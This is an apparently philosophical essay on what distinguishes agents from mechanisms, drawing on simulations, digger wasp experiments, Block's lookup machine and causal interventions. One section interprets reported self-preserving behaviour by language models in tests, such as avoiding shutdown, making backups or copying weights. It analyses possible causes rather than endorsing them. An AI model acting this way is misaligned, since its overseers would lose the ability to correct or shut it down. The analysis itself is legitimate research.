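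Another problem is that the amount of semantic information doesn't distinguish helpful responses from harmful ones, because it counts bits that affect viability in either direction. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it could score as highly as a normal bacterium. The mutant's information would have a negative viability value, since scrambling that information would help it live longer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert welcome this negative value because it gives a sense in which a system can be mistaken. They leave open which of their measures would best identify agents.

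The measure also depends on a viability function, which the scientist chooses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this but argue that the choice is less arbitrary than choosing a goal for the system, because a viability function has to apply to any physical system and because almost any goal that takes time requires the system to continue existing. They hope that researchers will eventually derive the function from the dynamics of the system and its environment. For now, the measure can show that information helps a system meet a standard of persistence, but not that the standard is the system's own.

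### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the measure to a more realistic simulation. A forager moves at constant speed across a flat area where food appears and decays. It burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when the fuel runs out. When food comes within a detection radius R, the forager turns towards it and keeps going until the food is within a smaller collection radius r.

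Sowinski and colleagues added noise to the sensor, so that the forager set off at an angle to the true direction. The noise level η runs from 0, for a perfect sensor, to 1, for a direction chosen at random, and each detection supplies log₂(1/η) bits. They measured how long the forager lived in 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

Small errors made almost no difference. Beyond a critical noise level, which they call the semantic threshold, expected lifetime fell sharply. The threshold has a simple geometrical explanation, because a forager that sets off slightly wrong still collects the food if its path passes within r of it. The critical level is

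η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

If the forager can detect food from ten times the distance at which it can collect it, the largest harmless error is about 6 degrees, and it needs about 5 bits per detection. More precise information is of almost no use. The threshold did not change when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or had it search in other ways, for example by wandering at random between meals.

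The experiment shows that scrambling can reveal how much information a system needs to last, but not that the forager acts for its own continuation. The forager turns towards food the same way whether its tank is full or nearly empty, so its need for fuel does not regulate its movement. Barandiaran and colleagues would therefore deny it the kind of agency they ascribe to a bacterium whose metabolism affects its swimming. The forager's sensor and body also never wear out, and nothing it does maintains them.

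Sowinski and colleagues call their viability measure endogenous, meaning it comes from within the system. The forager's lifetime does follow from how the simulation works, but a programmer decided that a fuel level of zero would count as death. Real chemistry would avoid this difficulty. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, describes proposals to study semantic information in a flow reactor and in synthetic cells, where a chemical message could change what a cell does.

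### Patterns that hold themselves together

In the forager simulation, the programmer supplies the body, the sensor and the fuel tank. It is more demanding to start without any bodies and see whether one forms. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*. They used Lenia, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states according to those of their neighbours. In Lenia, all the cells that can form a pattern follow the same rules, and each holds a value between 0 and 1.

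Earlier researchers had found patterns that glide across the Lenia grid, growing at the front and dissolving at the back, but collisions often destroyed them. Hamon and colleagues searched for update rules and starting shapes that would produce patterns able to form a body, keep it together and get past obstacles.

Their search program picked a target position on the grid and took the settings that had previously brought a pattern closest to it. It then adjusted these settings in many small steps, each of which reduced the error. As the search went on, the targets moved further away, into a region where the program scattered obstacles at random. Patterns had no separate sense organs and could detect an obstacle only through the deformation it caused.

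To qualify as a "sensorimotor agent", a pattern had to remain a single stable object for longer than the training runs, travel a minimum distance and survive at least 95 per cent of a set of obstacle tests. Ten independent searches produced 1,600 sets of parameters. Of these, 486 gave stable moving patterns, and 261 of those passed the obstacle test. One search found no qualifying pattern. For comparison, Hamon and colleagues tried 117,000 random sets of parameters, which gave 30 stable moving patterns, 20 of them robust to obstacles.

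The best patterns also coped with conditions that the search had not included. They nearly always survived among as many as 48 obstacles, though fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of a pattern, it rebuilt its shape and changed direction. Several patterns placed on the same grid often stayed separate, even though they consisted of identical cells and had developed alone. Some collisions produced a third pattern that behaved like the other two.

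These patterns can reasonably be counted as individuals, because the activity of their cells keeps them distinct from the rest of the grid without an observer drawing a boundary. They are also precarious in one respect, since a pattern that loses the balance between growth and decay vanishes or spreads without limit. Many small or symmetrical starting shapes died out. Turning away from an obstacle helps a pattern avoid these outcomes. People tuned the rules of the patterns' world, but this does not count against the patterns, because on the self-maintenance account what is good for a system now does not depend on its history.

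The patterns do not need food or energy, as Hamon and colleagues acknowledge, and the rules let new material appear without using any up, so a pattern never has to seek anything out in order to last. It is also hard to tell whether a pattern steers away from danger or simply changes direction as it recovers from damage. The scrambling test is little help because a pattern senses an obstacle by being deformed and has no separate sensor to scramble. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding food and a fixed supply of matter to later versions. A pattern that changed course when short of food, before it began to break up, would be a much stronger case.

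When a pattern in a simulation vanishes, a real arrangement of physical states in the computer's memory ceases to exist. Some people may still object that nothing in a simulation really survives or dies, because the computer is unaffected. Whether such a pattern can be an agent depends on whether agency requires a network of material processes or only one with the right organisation. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition allows the second answer, though many who link agency closely to life would reject it.

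Other simulations look for self-maintenance in behaviour instead of bodies. A simple simulated robot's sensors and motors are coupled to a medium that records how the robot moved in each situation. A record fades over time but grows stronger when the robot repeats the movement. The robot can form habits that last only because it keeps performing them, and some of these habits adjust to changes in the environment in ways that help them continue. Under the 2009 definition, such a habit arguably counts as an individual with its own norms. But the robot gains nothing from the habit's persistence, and a habit that kept it circling a lamp until its battery ran out would be successful by the same standard.

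### Is a designer's "energy" variable a real stake?

Engineers often give robots and learning programs an internal variable to regulate, such as an "energy" level that falls with each movement and rises at a charging point. A program might receive a reward for keeping this level within a certain range. After training, it may explore when energy is plentiful and return to charge before it runs out, so it responds to its own condition, unlike Sowinski and colleagues' forager.

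This resembles a requirement of enactive AI, which draws on the view that minds arise from the activity by which living things maintain themselves and engage with their surroundings. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses the principle that an artificial agent must actively regulate its exchanges with its environment in relation to a viability constraint, and that the environment must be able to endanger the agent. The paper adds that a system would need to regulate its own regulation, because the demands on it change as it and its surroundings evolve together. A program with a fixed energy range and a fixed reward does not change how it regulates itself.

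One way to test whether a variable is a real stake for a system is to remove the rule that gives it consequences. If a programmer deletes the line that ends the run when "energy" reaches zero, the program carries on with an energy level of minus 500. The number mattered only because of a rule the programmer wrote, much as the thermostat's 20 degrees mattered only because somebody chose it. By contrast, relabelling a bacterium's sugar would not protect it from starvation.

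A real battery is different, because a robot stops when its battery is flat, regardless of its software. But the robot usually stays intact, so someone can recharge it a month later and it will carry on as before, whereas a bacterium that has starved to death cannot be revived with sugar. The robot therefore depends on its battery more for its activity than for its existence. Even if a robot could gather its own fuel, it would still depend on people to replace its worn motors and sensors.

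Money may be a closer artificial parallel to food. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) applies the 2009 conditions to an autonomous software agent on a public blockchain, a shared digital ledger that many computers maintain. It treats normativity only as an economic precondition, that a certain quantity stay above zero. If a program had to earn the money that paid for its computing, running out would have consequences that did not depend on a label in its code. The program would still not make the computers it ran on, and its code could remain in storage after it went bankrupt. The paper is right to describe solvency as a precondition, since having to pay for its own computing does not by itself give a program interests.

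### Language models and the 2009 conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions for minimal agency to language models, with ChatGPT as their main example. They conclude that language models fail two of the conditions, individuality and normativity, and partly fail the third, interactional asymmetry.

Unlike a cell, which produces itself through its own activity, a language model produces text. After training, answering a question normally does not change the model's parameters. People and other machines make the model, store it and keep it running. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it with Leonard Shelby, the main character in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. The comparison describes well how these systems use stored text, but it credits them with too much individuality,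 because Leonard's body keeps itself alive whatever he remembers.

A model fails the normativity requirement because it is not precarious. It does not break down if it answers badly, and developers supplied the error measure used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe its output as "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts in which people expressed their purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. On this view, a model can produce a sensible plan for a journey without having any purpose of its own.

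They also argue that a model can often find its mistakes when asked but does not recognise them unprompted. This is the weakest part of their case because, as they note elsewhere, developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But the main argument does not depend on whether models notice mistakes. A model that corrects its arithmetic halfway through an answer is following a standard of correct arithmetic, which has nothing to do with whether the model continues to exist.

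It is less clear whether language models show interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros call a model reactive because a prompt starts it and it then follows a path that is fixed apart from chance. However, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly shapes its own path. Memory, tools and planning increase this effect, and a language-model agent may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions bring the system closer to being the source of its interactions, but they think it still falls short because it has no individuality or norms of its own to guide them.

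A model's performance can affect whether it lasts. If a chatbot's answers had no connection with users' questions, the company would soon withdraw it. Scrambling that connection would therefore reduce the chatbot's viability, so it could score highly on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. But, as with the smoke alarm, people keep the chatbot running because it is useful to them, and the chatbot need not register that its future is in question.

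Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "interlocutor automata" and compare ChatGPT to a library that talks, but they do not conclude that the models are trivial. An automaton, in their sense, can carry out complex operations without supervision but cannot define its own identity or norms. They reserve the word "action" for what an agent does by its own norms, and call the same thing an "operation" when a machine does it.

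### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define mental states by how they respond to inputs, affect one another and produce behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models can easily count as agents on this approach. For example, you might take an umbrella because you have read that it will rain and you know that umbrellas keep people dry. A language model can draw the same inference and could tell you to take the umbrella, even though it can't pick one up itself.

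A functionalist could say that a system acts for its own continuation if it monitors its own operation, detects threats to it and takes effective steps against them, even if its parts would not decay without its activity. If a person became immune to ageing, hunger and injury, we would not conclude that she had stopped acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros object that not every output of a system is an action. Someone acts when they reach for a bicycle, but not when the wind pushes them towards it. A functionalist can also distinguish these cases, by whether the movement came from the person's beliefs and intentions, so the example does not refute functionalism. Barandiaran and Almendros disagree with functionalists over what makes continued operation a system's own goal.

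Suppose a program backs itself up whenever a shutdown is approaching, because its instructions include the line "stay running". If a programmer deletes that line, the backups stop, and shutdown is no longer a failure for the program in any sense. If a biologist disables a bacterium's ability to detect sugar, it also stops swimming towards sugar, but starvation is still bad for it because it needs sugar to survive. Functionalists can reply that the program had the goal for as long as the instruction was there, and that people's goals can change too. That seems a fair defence of the claim that the program had a goal, but it does not show that the program had a stake in achieving it.

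### Interpreting self-preserving behaviour

Language models have shown self-preserving behaviour in tests. At least three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true at once.

A system may avoid shutdown as a means to completing its assigned task. It cannot finish a report once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task that takes time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out more generally that a system nearly always has to keep existing to achieve a goal given to it from outside. If this explains the behaviour, the system should stop avoiding shutdown when shutdown would not hinder the task, for example because another system is ready to take over. It should shut itself down if the task were to do so safely.

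The model may instead be reproducing a pattern in human writing. People who fear death wrote much of its training text, which also includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model continuing such a story can produce words or commands that would protect it, with no goal beyond continuing the text fittingly. If so, its behaviour should depend heavily on how the situation is worded and on the character the model has been given. It might also include useless gestures, such as pleading with a timer. Imitation can still do harm, because a language-model agent's commands take effect whatever produced them.

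A system that acts to avoid shutdown might also do so because it has a stake of its own in continuing to operate. If so, the behaviour should persist across different tasks and wordings, and should respond to real threats to the system rather than to words such as "shutdown". But training could produce the same pattern without a stake. If developers reward completed tasks, and systems that stay in operation complete more of them, training may strengthen a general tendency to stay in operation, even when this serves no current task. The tendency would resemble a drive produced by natural selection, but whether shutdown was bad for the system would remain an open question.

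Changing the task and the wording can therefore help distinguish acting as a means to an end from imitation. Neither change can show that the system has a stake in its own continuation, because that also depends on how the system is organised and whether it has anything to lose.

### What would be continuing?

When an animal avoids death, there is little doubt about what it is preserving, because its body, current activity and memories normally end together. In a language-model system, the counterparts of these can end separately. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it is hard to say whether the system is the text being processed, the transformer (the network of operations that processes it) or the underlying hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is computing.

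At least three things could be the "itself" in "preserves itself".

| Candidate | What would end it | What its own activity does to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (the model's stored parameters) | Deletion of every copy | Normally nothing, since running the model leaves them unchanged |
| A running copy | Stopping the program | Little, since operators and ordinary software keep it running and can start another |
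| A conversation or task record | Deletion of the text, or loss of the thread when the text grows too long | Each reply extends it, and an agent may summarise its own notes so that work can continue |

A language model's weights are the most durable candidate for what continues, but they are a poor match for a living thing because they can sit on a disk for years, unchanged, without doing anything. A running copy is easier to stop, but an identical copy can continue from the same text within seconds, so it is hard to say what is lost beyond that time.

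A conversation comes closer to maintaining itself. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long task may fail unless something condenses the earlier steps. An agent that does this by rewriting its notes helps the task continue. But the notes do not decay if the agent stops. Someone can save them, resume the task a year later with a different model, or make two copies and continue each separately.

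These candidates can also have conflicting interests, if they have interests at all. A model that copied its weights to another computer would preserve the weights, but the conversation in which it did so might end a minute later. An agent that passed its notes to a fresh copy and then stopped would preserve the task but end the run. Anyone who claims that a language model has acted to preserve itself needs to say which of these it preserved and why losing it would be a loss to the system.

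## What kind of sensitivity to context separates an agent from a fixed mapping?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have often cited the digger wasp as an example of a mere mechanism, even though it has a body to maintain and young to feed, and so has more to lose than a language model does. They cite it because of how it supposedly behaves when someone moves its prey. Their reasoning relies on context sensitivity, the idea that an agent's behaviour should vary with what is relevant in the circumstances. The wasp in the story seems to miss something obvious.

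### The wasp and its retellings

The best-known version of the story, in which the prey is a cricket, comes from a 1963 book about the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. He wrote that one wasp went back in to inspect her burrow forty times in a row as someone kept moving the cricket away from the entrance, and he compared this to a computer running stored subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp's genus *Sphex*, for mindless routine that looks intelligent. Daniel Dennett used the story over thirty years, partly to raise the worry that humans might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

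Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the *Sphex* anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But when he tried the same trick on another colony of the same species, the wasps soon began dragging the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. The retellings left this out. Wooldridge's probable source mentions, in the same paragraph, that George and Elizabeth Peckham had tested an American *Sphex* that stopped going in to check after several trials.

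Later tests also gave mixed results. In the most systematic one, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the pattern and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had found in 1959 that some wasps of a related genus use the trip inside to turn round before grasping the prey. The repetition may therefore seem pointless only because observers assume that the trip is just an inspection.

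Digger wasps respond to their circumstances in more impressive ways too. Some species feed their young over several days and inspect the nest before bringing more food. Gerard Baerends and his wife gave such wasps plaster nests so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found during her inspection affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next.

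In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp* (2026), Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps that were about to inspect a nest, and 22 of 25 refused. When they made the offer just after an inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 accepted. Oi and colleagues conclude that the wasps' response depends on what they learn inside the nest. This result alone would also fit a simpler rule, such as accepting food whenever the nest has just been opened, but the experiment with plaster nests supports their interpretation.

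Jeremy Field and his colleagues found that a digger wasp mother can keep track of up to nine nests. Of 1,293 food deliveries, only 1.5 per cent went to another female's nest. When the researchers swapped a mother's first caterpillar for a larger one, she waited longer before bringing more food to that nest and started nests for other offspring in the meantime.

These findings remove one argument against the wasp's agency, but they don't show that she is an agent. A wasp that drags her prey in after four interruptions may simply have a slightly longer routine of inspecting the first four times and then stopping.

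### Any context can become part of the input

The same move works for any behaviour. A fixed mapping assigns one action to each input. Suppose a wasp finds her prey out of place and inspects the burrow, then later finds it out of place in exactly the same way and drags it in. If the input is only what she sees at the time, no fixed mapping fits her behaviour. But we can enlarge the input to include everything she has seen and done so far:

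h_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

If h_t is everything a person has observed and done before choosing her action a_t, then a_t = f(h_t), where f never changes. Such an f always exists because her history grows with every step, so the same history never occurs twice in her life. If chance plays a part, f gives a probability for each action. The same is true of a program that learns, because its starting state, learning rule and history together determine what it does next.

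We can also describe people with a fixed mapping, so context sensitivity cannot mean the absence of one. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, stress that an organism's past changes how it operates, so its response need not depend only on its previous state. This is important, but the function f already takes the whole past as its input.

A more radical answer is that agents are partly indeterminate. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami conjecture that when the meaning of a situation affects what an organism does, the processes in its body become less predictable, and that researchers could in principle measure this. They acknowledge that the idea is speculative. Unpredictability alone would not be enough to make a system an agent, since a robot that steered by radioactive decay would be unpredictable without being sensitive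 to anything that mattered.

If every system has a fixed mapping, an account of context sensitivity has to address what kind of mapping a system has or how the system carries it out.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that converses by typed messages for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many strings of letters in that time. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine picks at random from the conversations that begin with those three sentences, types the fourth, and so on.

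The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the user types, and the reply fits everything said so far, but Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He means intelligence in the sense of thought or reason, but his example extends to action. If a robot's sensors can distinguish only a finite number of patterns, the robot could meet only finitely many sequences of patterns in a given period, and programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each. The robot would then behave sensibly in every possible situation by looking up what to do.

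Nobody could build the conversation machine as described. On an estimate that Block calls arbitrary, the list would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block is arguing against the claim that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly. If that were true, a machine with this ability and no intelligence would be logically impossible, and Block thinks such a machine is plainly logically possible.

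Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence partly because its replies echo other people's intelligence. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. The deeper problem is that its processing is so elementary. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits he cannot say much more about it.

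*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. If this is right, behaviour might be enough to tell agents from lookup tables. But Block's programmers chose the replies because a sensible person might give them.

### Compact organisation

The most obvious problem with Block's machine is its size. A table that covers every combination of n yes-or-no features needs 2ⁿ rows, or 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. A system that does as well with far less storage must exploit regularities in its surroundings. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to prevent this kind of exponential growth. One could therefore require an agent to respond to context without storing a separate answer for each case.

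Block replies that this requirement concerns internal processes, so anyone who adopts it concedes his main point. That is a problem for behaviourists, but a criterion of agency need not rest on behaviour alone.

His other objection is more troublesome. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to cope with the situations it meets, a trimmed version of the lookup machine might manage that for a short conversation. If the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, because our own ways of solving problems may also become unmanageable as the problems get longer. Block also describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot act as you would. He doubts that this computer thinks, even though it has no giant table, but concedes that he has not fully argued for this.

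Compactness shows that a system works out its responses instead of retrieving them, which rules out Block's machine, but it does not show whether the system has goals. A pocket calculator is compact, since it can add any of the roughly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers with a small circuit. A basic thermostat is even more compact, since a table for it needs only two rows.

### Success where nobody made provision

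Block considers the objection that, by his reasoning, any intelligent machine would only be displaying its programmers' intelligence. He answers that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents did much to produce it. When the lookup machine makes a pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun.

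This is a reason to look at circumstances nobody planned for. If a system succeeds there, its designers cannot have stored the answer. Teschner reported a natural example in a wasp he numbered 91, which had dug her burrow on a steep sandy slope. Six times she brought a caterpillar up to the entrance, let go of it to turn round, and failed to grab it again in time. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. This looks like a new solution to an unusual problem, although a single success could be luck. Repeated use of the same method would be better evidence.

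It is hard to say, however, when designers have provided for a situation. A calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, but its designers provided for them by building in a general rule. Designers also give learning programs a general rule, the one by which they learn. The difference seems to be one of degree, depending on how much of the solution came from the designers and how much the system had to find out. This is especially hard to judge for a language model, because its training text may have contained something very similar to a problem that appears new. Researchers therefore also test these systems in deliberately altered settings.

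Success also has to be judged against a standard. AlphaZero's original moves were good because they helped it win, and winning was its designers' goal. Success in new circumstances can therefore show that a system's methods are its own, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal of its own.

### Three delivery robots

Perhaps an agent differs from a fixed mapping in that it can change which features it treats as relevant. For example, suppose a robot carries glass vials from a pharmacy to a clinic every morning, normally along Mill Street, which takes 10 minutes. One day a fallen tree blocks Mill Street, so the robot must take either Canal Road, which is cobbled and takes 14 minutes, or Park Lane, which is smooth and takes 18.

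A robot uses a lookup table with a rule to take Canal Road if Mill Street is blocked. The rule works when only Mill Street is blocked, but if Canal Road is blocked too and nobody wrote a rule for that combination, the robot stops. To cover every combination of open and blocked streets in a district with 20 streets, the table would need 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rows.

A robot with a planner instead stores a map with each street's travel time and a variable for whether the street is open. It calculates the quickest open route, so it can handle combinations of closures that its programmers never considered. Today it takes Canal Road, and the cobbles break three of the vials. It will take the same route tomorrow if the tree is still there, because broken vials don't affect travel times and the planner has no variable for the road surface.

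A third robot has a planner that can acquire new variables and a vibration sensor that engineers installed to detect worn wheels. After several bad deliveries, it registers that breakages tend to follow strong vibration and starts using expected vibration to choose routes. It now takes Park Lane when carrying vials but still takes Canal Road when carrying letters. It also slows down on a wooden bridge where nothing has broken yet. Expected vibration used to have no effect on its route, but now it does, though only when the cargo is fragile.

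The third robot starts taking vibration into account after a few mornings of breakage, whereas the ordinary planner never would, however much broke. An engineer could still describe the third robot by a single function, from all its sensor readings and past deliveries to its choice of route, but the two machines would still differ in what they would do.

The third robot could discover that vibration was relevant only because it already had the sensor. No system can respond to something that doesn't affect it, so there is no sharp line between choosing from a list of ten candidate features and combining thousands of readings into a feature that engineers have no name for. Vibration is also relevant only because the engineers decided to count breakages as failures. The clinic needs the vials intact, but the robot isn't harmed if they break.

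If agents had to be able to change which features they treat as relevant, *E. coli*, the standard example of minimal agency, would probably not qualify. It can detect only what its receptors respond to, and an individual cell has little scope to add new ones. The ability to change what counts as relevant seems better suited to distinguishing more flexible agents from simpler ones than to separating agents from everything else.

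### The problem of relevance

The third robot found that vibration mattered, but it might equally have looked at the day of the week or the colours of parked cars. How can a system find what matters without examining everything?

This question grew out of a narrower one, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could reason about their effects, but they found that they also had to state what each action left unchanged. For example, painting a door does not move it or warm the room. A program with 50 actions and 100 facts might need nearly 5,000 such statements. Logicians later found methods that required fewer statements, but philosophers had by then taken up the broader question of how a system can tell which of the many things it knows are relevant to its present situation. Dennett imagined a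 robot that was destroyed by a bomb while it was still working out irrelevant consequences of its plan. In his example, an improved model was also destroyed, while it was listing the consequences it should ignore.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that more rules would not help a system pick out the relevant facts. A rule for doing so is itself appropriate only in some situations, so the system would need another rule for recognising those situations, and so on. He thought people escape this regress because their skills and concerns already shape what they notice. For example, a cook who smells burning checks the stove without first considering the kitchen tiles and dismissing them as irrelevant.

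Kiverstein and colleagues develop this idea by equating the problem of relevance with the problem of building a system that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. Building machines that physically produce themselves has proved difficult, so they favour machines with self-sustaining habits, like the simulated robot whose habits lasted only because it kept performing them. A human example is drinking coffee every morning, which need not be good for the person's health. A robot with such habits would encounter its surroundings as helping or hindering those habits, so it would not have to sort through a neutral list of facts.

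This plausibly explains why anything is relevant to a system, but it explains less convincingly how the system finds out what is relevant. A bacterium that meets an antibiotic has a lot at stake even if it can't detect the drug. A system with many habits would also have to determine which one fits the present situation, and that looks like the original problem again. Kiverstein and colleagues would answer that the system's past interactions have already shaped what it perceives. This is reasonable for familiar situations, but the hard cases are those in which something starts to matter for the first time.

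They hope to make the proposal precise with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Free energy measures the mismatch between the sensory states a system expects, given the kind of thing it is, and the ones it gets. An animal that eats before its blood sugar falls too far keeps its free energy low. But the framework also fits two pendulums hanging from the same beam. As their swings synchronize, we can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore reserve the term "adaptive active inference" for systems that select among courses of action according to the free energy they expect each to produce over time, which pendulums cannot do.

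Critics object that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical relation between system and environment, and that a system which keeps returning to a steady state loses its history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems never fully settle. However, they know of no one who has yet built the models needed to show that this approach works for self-sustaining habits.

### Learning relevance from data

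On a different view, a system can learn what is relevant from examples even if it has nothing at stake. Training adjusts a network so that whatever helps reduce its errors has more influence on its output. A spam filter can learn that a certain phrase matters in messages from strangers but not in messages from colleagues, even though spam doesn't harm the filter. AlphaZero learned which features of a chess position matter for winning, although its designers gave it no list of them.

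This also offers a way to avoid Dreyfus's regress. Most of the searching happens during training, and afterwards the network responds to a new case without consulting a rule about which facts are relevant. In that respect it is more like the skills Dreyfus had in mind than the rule-based programs he criticised. *20 years after the embodied mind* (2013) takes a related position, arguing that a body is probably not necessary for cognition and that manipulating symbols by their form is often enough. That supports only part of the case, since a system without a body could still have a stake in something.

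Kiverstein and colleagues hold that a statistical correlation is not enough to make a state meaningful for the system that has it. They are probably right, but they use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably, and "relevant" can mean two things. Something can be relevant to an outcome, as frost in Brazil is to the price of coffee, or it can matter to someone, as the price of coffee does to a café owner. AlphaZero registers what is relevant to winning even though winning does not matter to it. Using the two words interchangeably makes it easy to move from the claim that nothing matters to a machine to the claim that it cannot tell what is relevant to an outcome.

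The argument from data is strong against the second of these claims but does not bear on the first. In 2022, Kiverstein and colleagues wrote that sensitivity to relevance had so far proved difficult to engineer. That is harder to maintain about relevance to a given task now that language-model agents work for hours, if unevenly, in settings their developers did not foresee. Whether anything matters to such a system depends on what it has to lose, and better performance is not evidence about that.

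### Staying on course

A weathervane responds to every change in the wind, but nobody thinks it is pursuing a goal. Suppose the third delivery robot started changing its route whenever the clinic repainted its sign, or abandoning the vials whenever someone whistled. It would be sensitive to more features of its surroundings than before, but a worse candidate for agency.

Fulda gives the example of neutrophils, white blood cells that pursue bacteria through the body. A neutrophil changes direction as the bacterium moves away, and this variation in its path is what keeps it on the same target. We can state the general pattern by dividing a system's circumstances into a part r that bears on its goal and a part i that does not. If π is its policy, then:

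- π(r, i) = π(r, i′), so a change in irrelevant circumstances leaves the action the same; and
- π(r, i) ≠ π(r′, i) whenever the change from r to r′ means that a different action would serve the goal better.

For the robot, the colour of the clinic's sign belongs to i and the fallen tree belongs to r. Block's machine could meet both conditions, so they are not sufficient for agency. Applying them also requires knowing the goal, because the same change can be relevant to one goal and irrelevant to another. To find out which goal a system has, a researcher usually needs to alter one feature at a time and see what else changes.

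An agent can also change its goals and still be steady. A courier who abandons a delivery to help an injured cyclist is still an agent, because something else she cares about explains the change. If she abandoned it because the address was in blue ink, nothing she cares about would explain the change. Similarly, if a language-model agent pursued one outcome when a user wrote "please find" and another when the user wrote "could you find", we would have reason to doubt that it had a stable goal.

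The twelve wasps that repeated the visit fifteen times in Brockmann's experiment followed a rigid method, but each time they also searched for the missing prey and brought it back. The five that gave up were less repetitive, but it is far from clear that this makes them better examples of agents.

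## What does changing a system's situation reveal that watching it does not?

Records of what a system does often don't show what the behaviour is for. Suppose two garden lamps come on at dusk and attract moths. A timer controls one, and an entomologist who collects moths switches the other on by hand. An observer who notes every evening whether each lamp is on and whether moths arrive will find the same pattern for both. Only the entomologist's lamp is on in order to attract moths, but the records don't show this.

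Suppose someone replaces both bulbs with a kind that moths ignore. The timer keeps switching its lamp on. After a few evenings without moths, the entomologist leaves hers off and puts out a dish of sugar instead. The new bulbs break the connection between light and moths, which only the entomologist was relying on. A neighbour who uses a lamp to light her path would also keep switching it on. The change therefore tests only for the aim of attracting moths, and a system that doesn't change its behaviour may still have other aims.

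### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between observing a value and setting it. Let L = 1 mean that a lamp is on and M = 1 that moths arrive. P(M = 1 | L = 1) is the probability that moths arrive on evenings when the lamp happens to be on. P(M = 1 | do(L = 1)) is the probability that moths arrive if someone turns the lamp on regardless of what normally controls it.

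These can differ a great deal. Suppose half of all evenings are warm, and a lamp's owner switches it on only when it is warm. Moths arrive on 80 per cent of warm evenings and 10 per cent of cold ones, whether the lamp is on or not. Then:

- P(M = 1 | L = 1) = 0.8, because the lamp is on only when it is warm; and
- P(M = 1 | do(L = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, because forcing the lamp on does not make the evening warm.

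P(M = 1 | do(L = 0)) is also 0.45, so this lamp has no effect on moths, although the records make it look very effective. If w stands for the weather, the general formulas are:

- P(m | l) = Σ P(w | l) P(m | w, l)
- P(m | do(l)) = Σ P(w) P(m | w, l)

Each sum runs over the possible kinds of weather. An intervention removes the weather's influence on the lamp and leaves everything else unchanged.

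Forcing the lamp on can show whether light brings moths, but not whether anyone wants them, because it overrides whatever controls the lamp. To test for an aim, a researcher has to leave that control in place and change how light affects moths, as the new bulbs do. Such interventions, which replace a relationship instead of fixing a value, are called soft interventions.

### Spoiling a rat's food

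Psychologists faced the same problem with rats that press a lever for food. A rat might press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or past rewards might have strengthened a tendency to press whenever the rat is in that box, whether or not it expects food. Both explanations predict that the rat will press the lever in ordinary circumstances.

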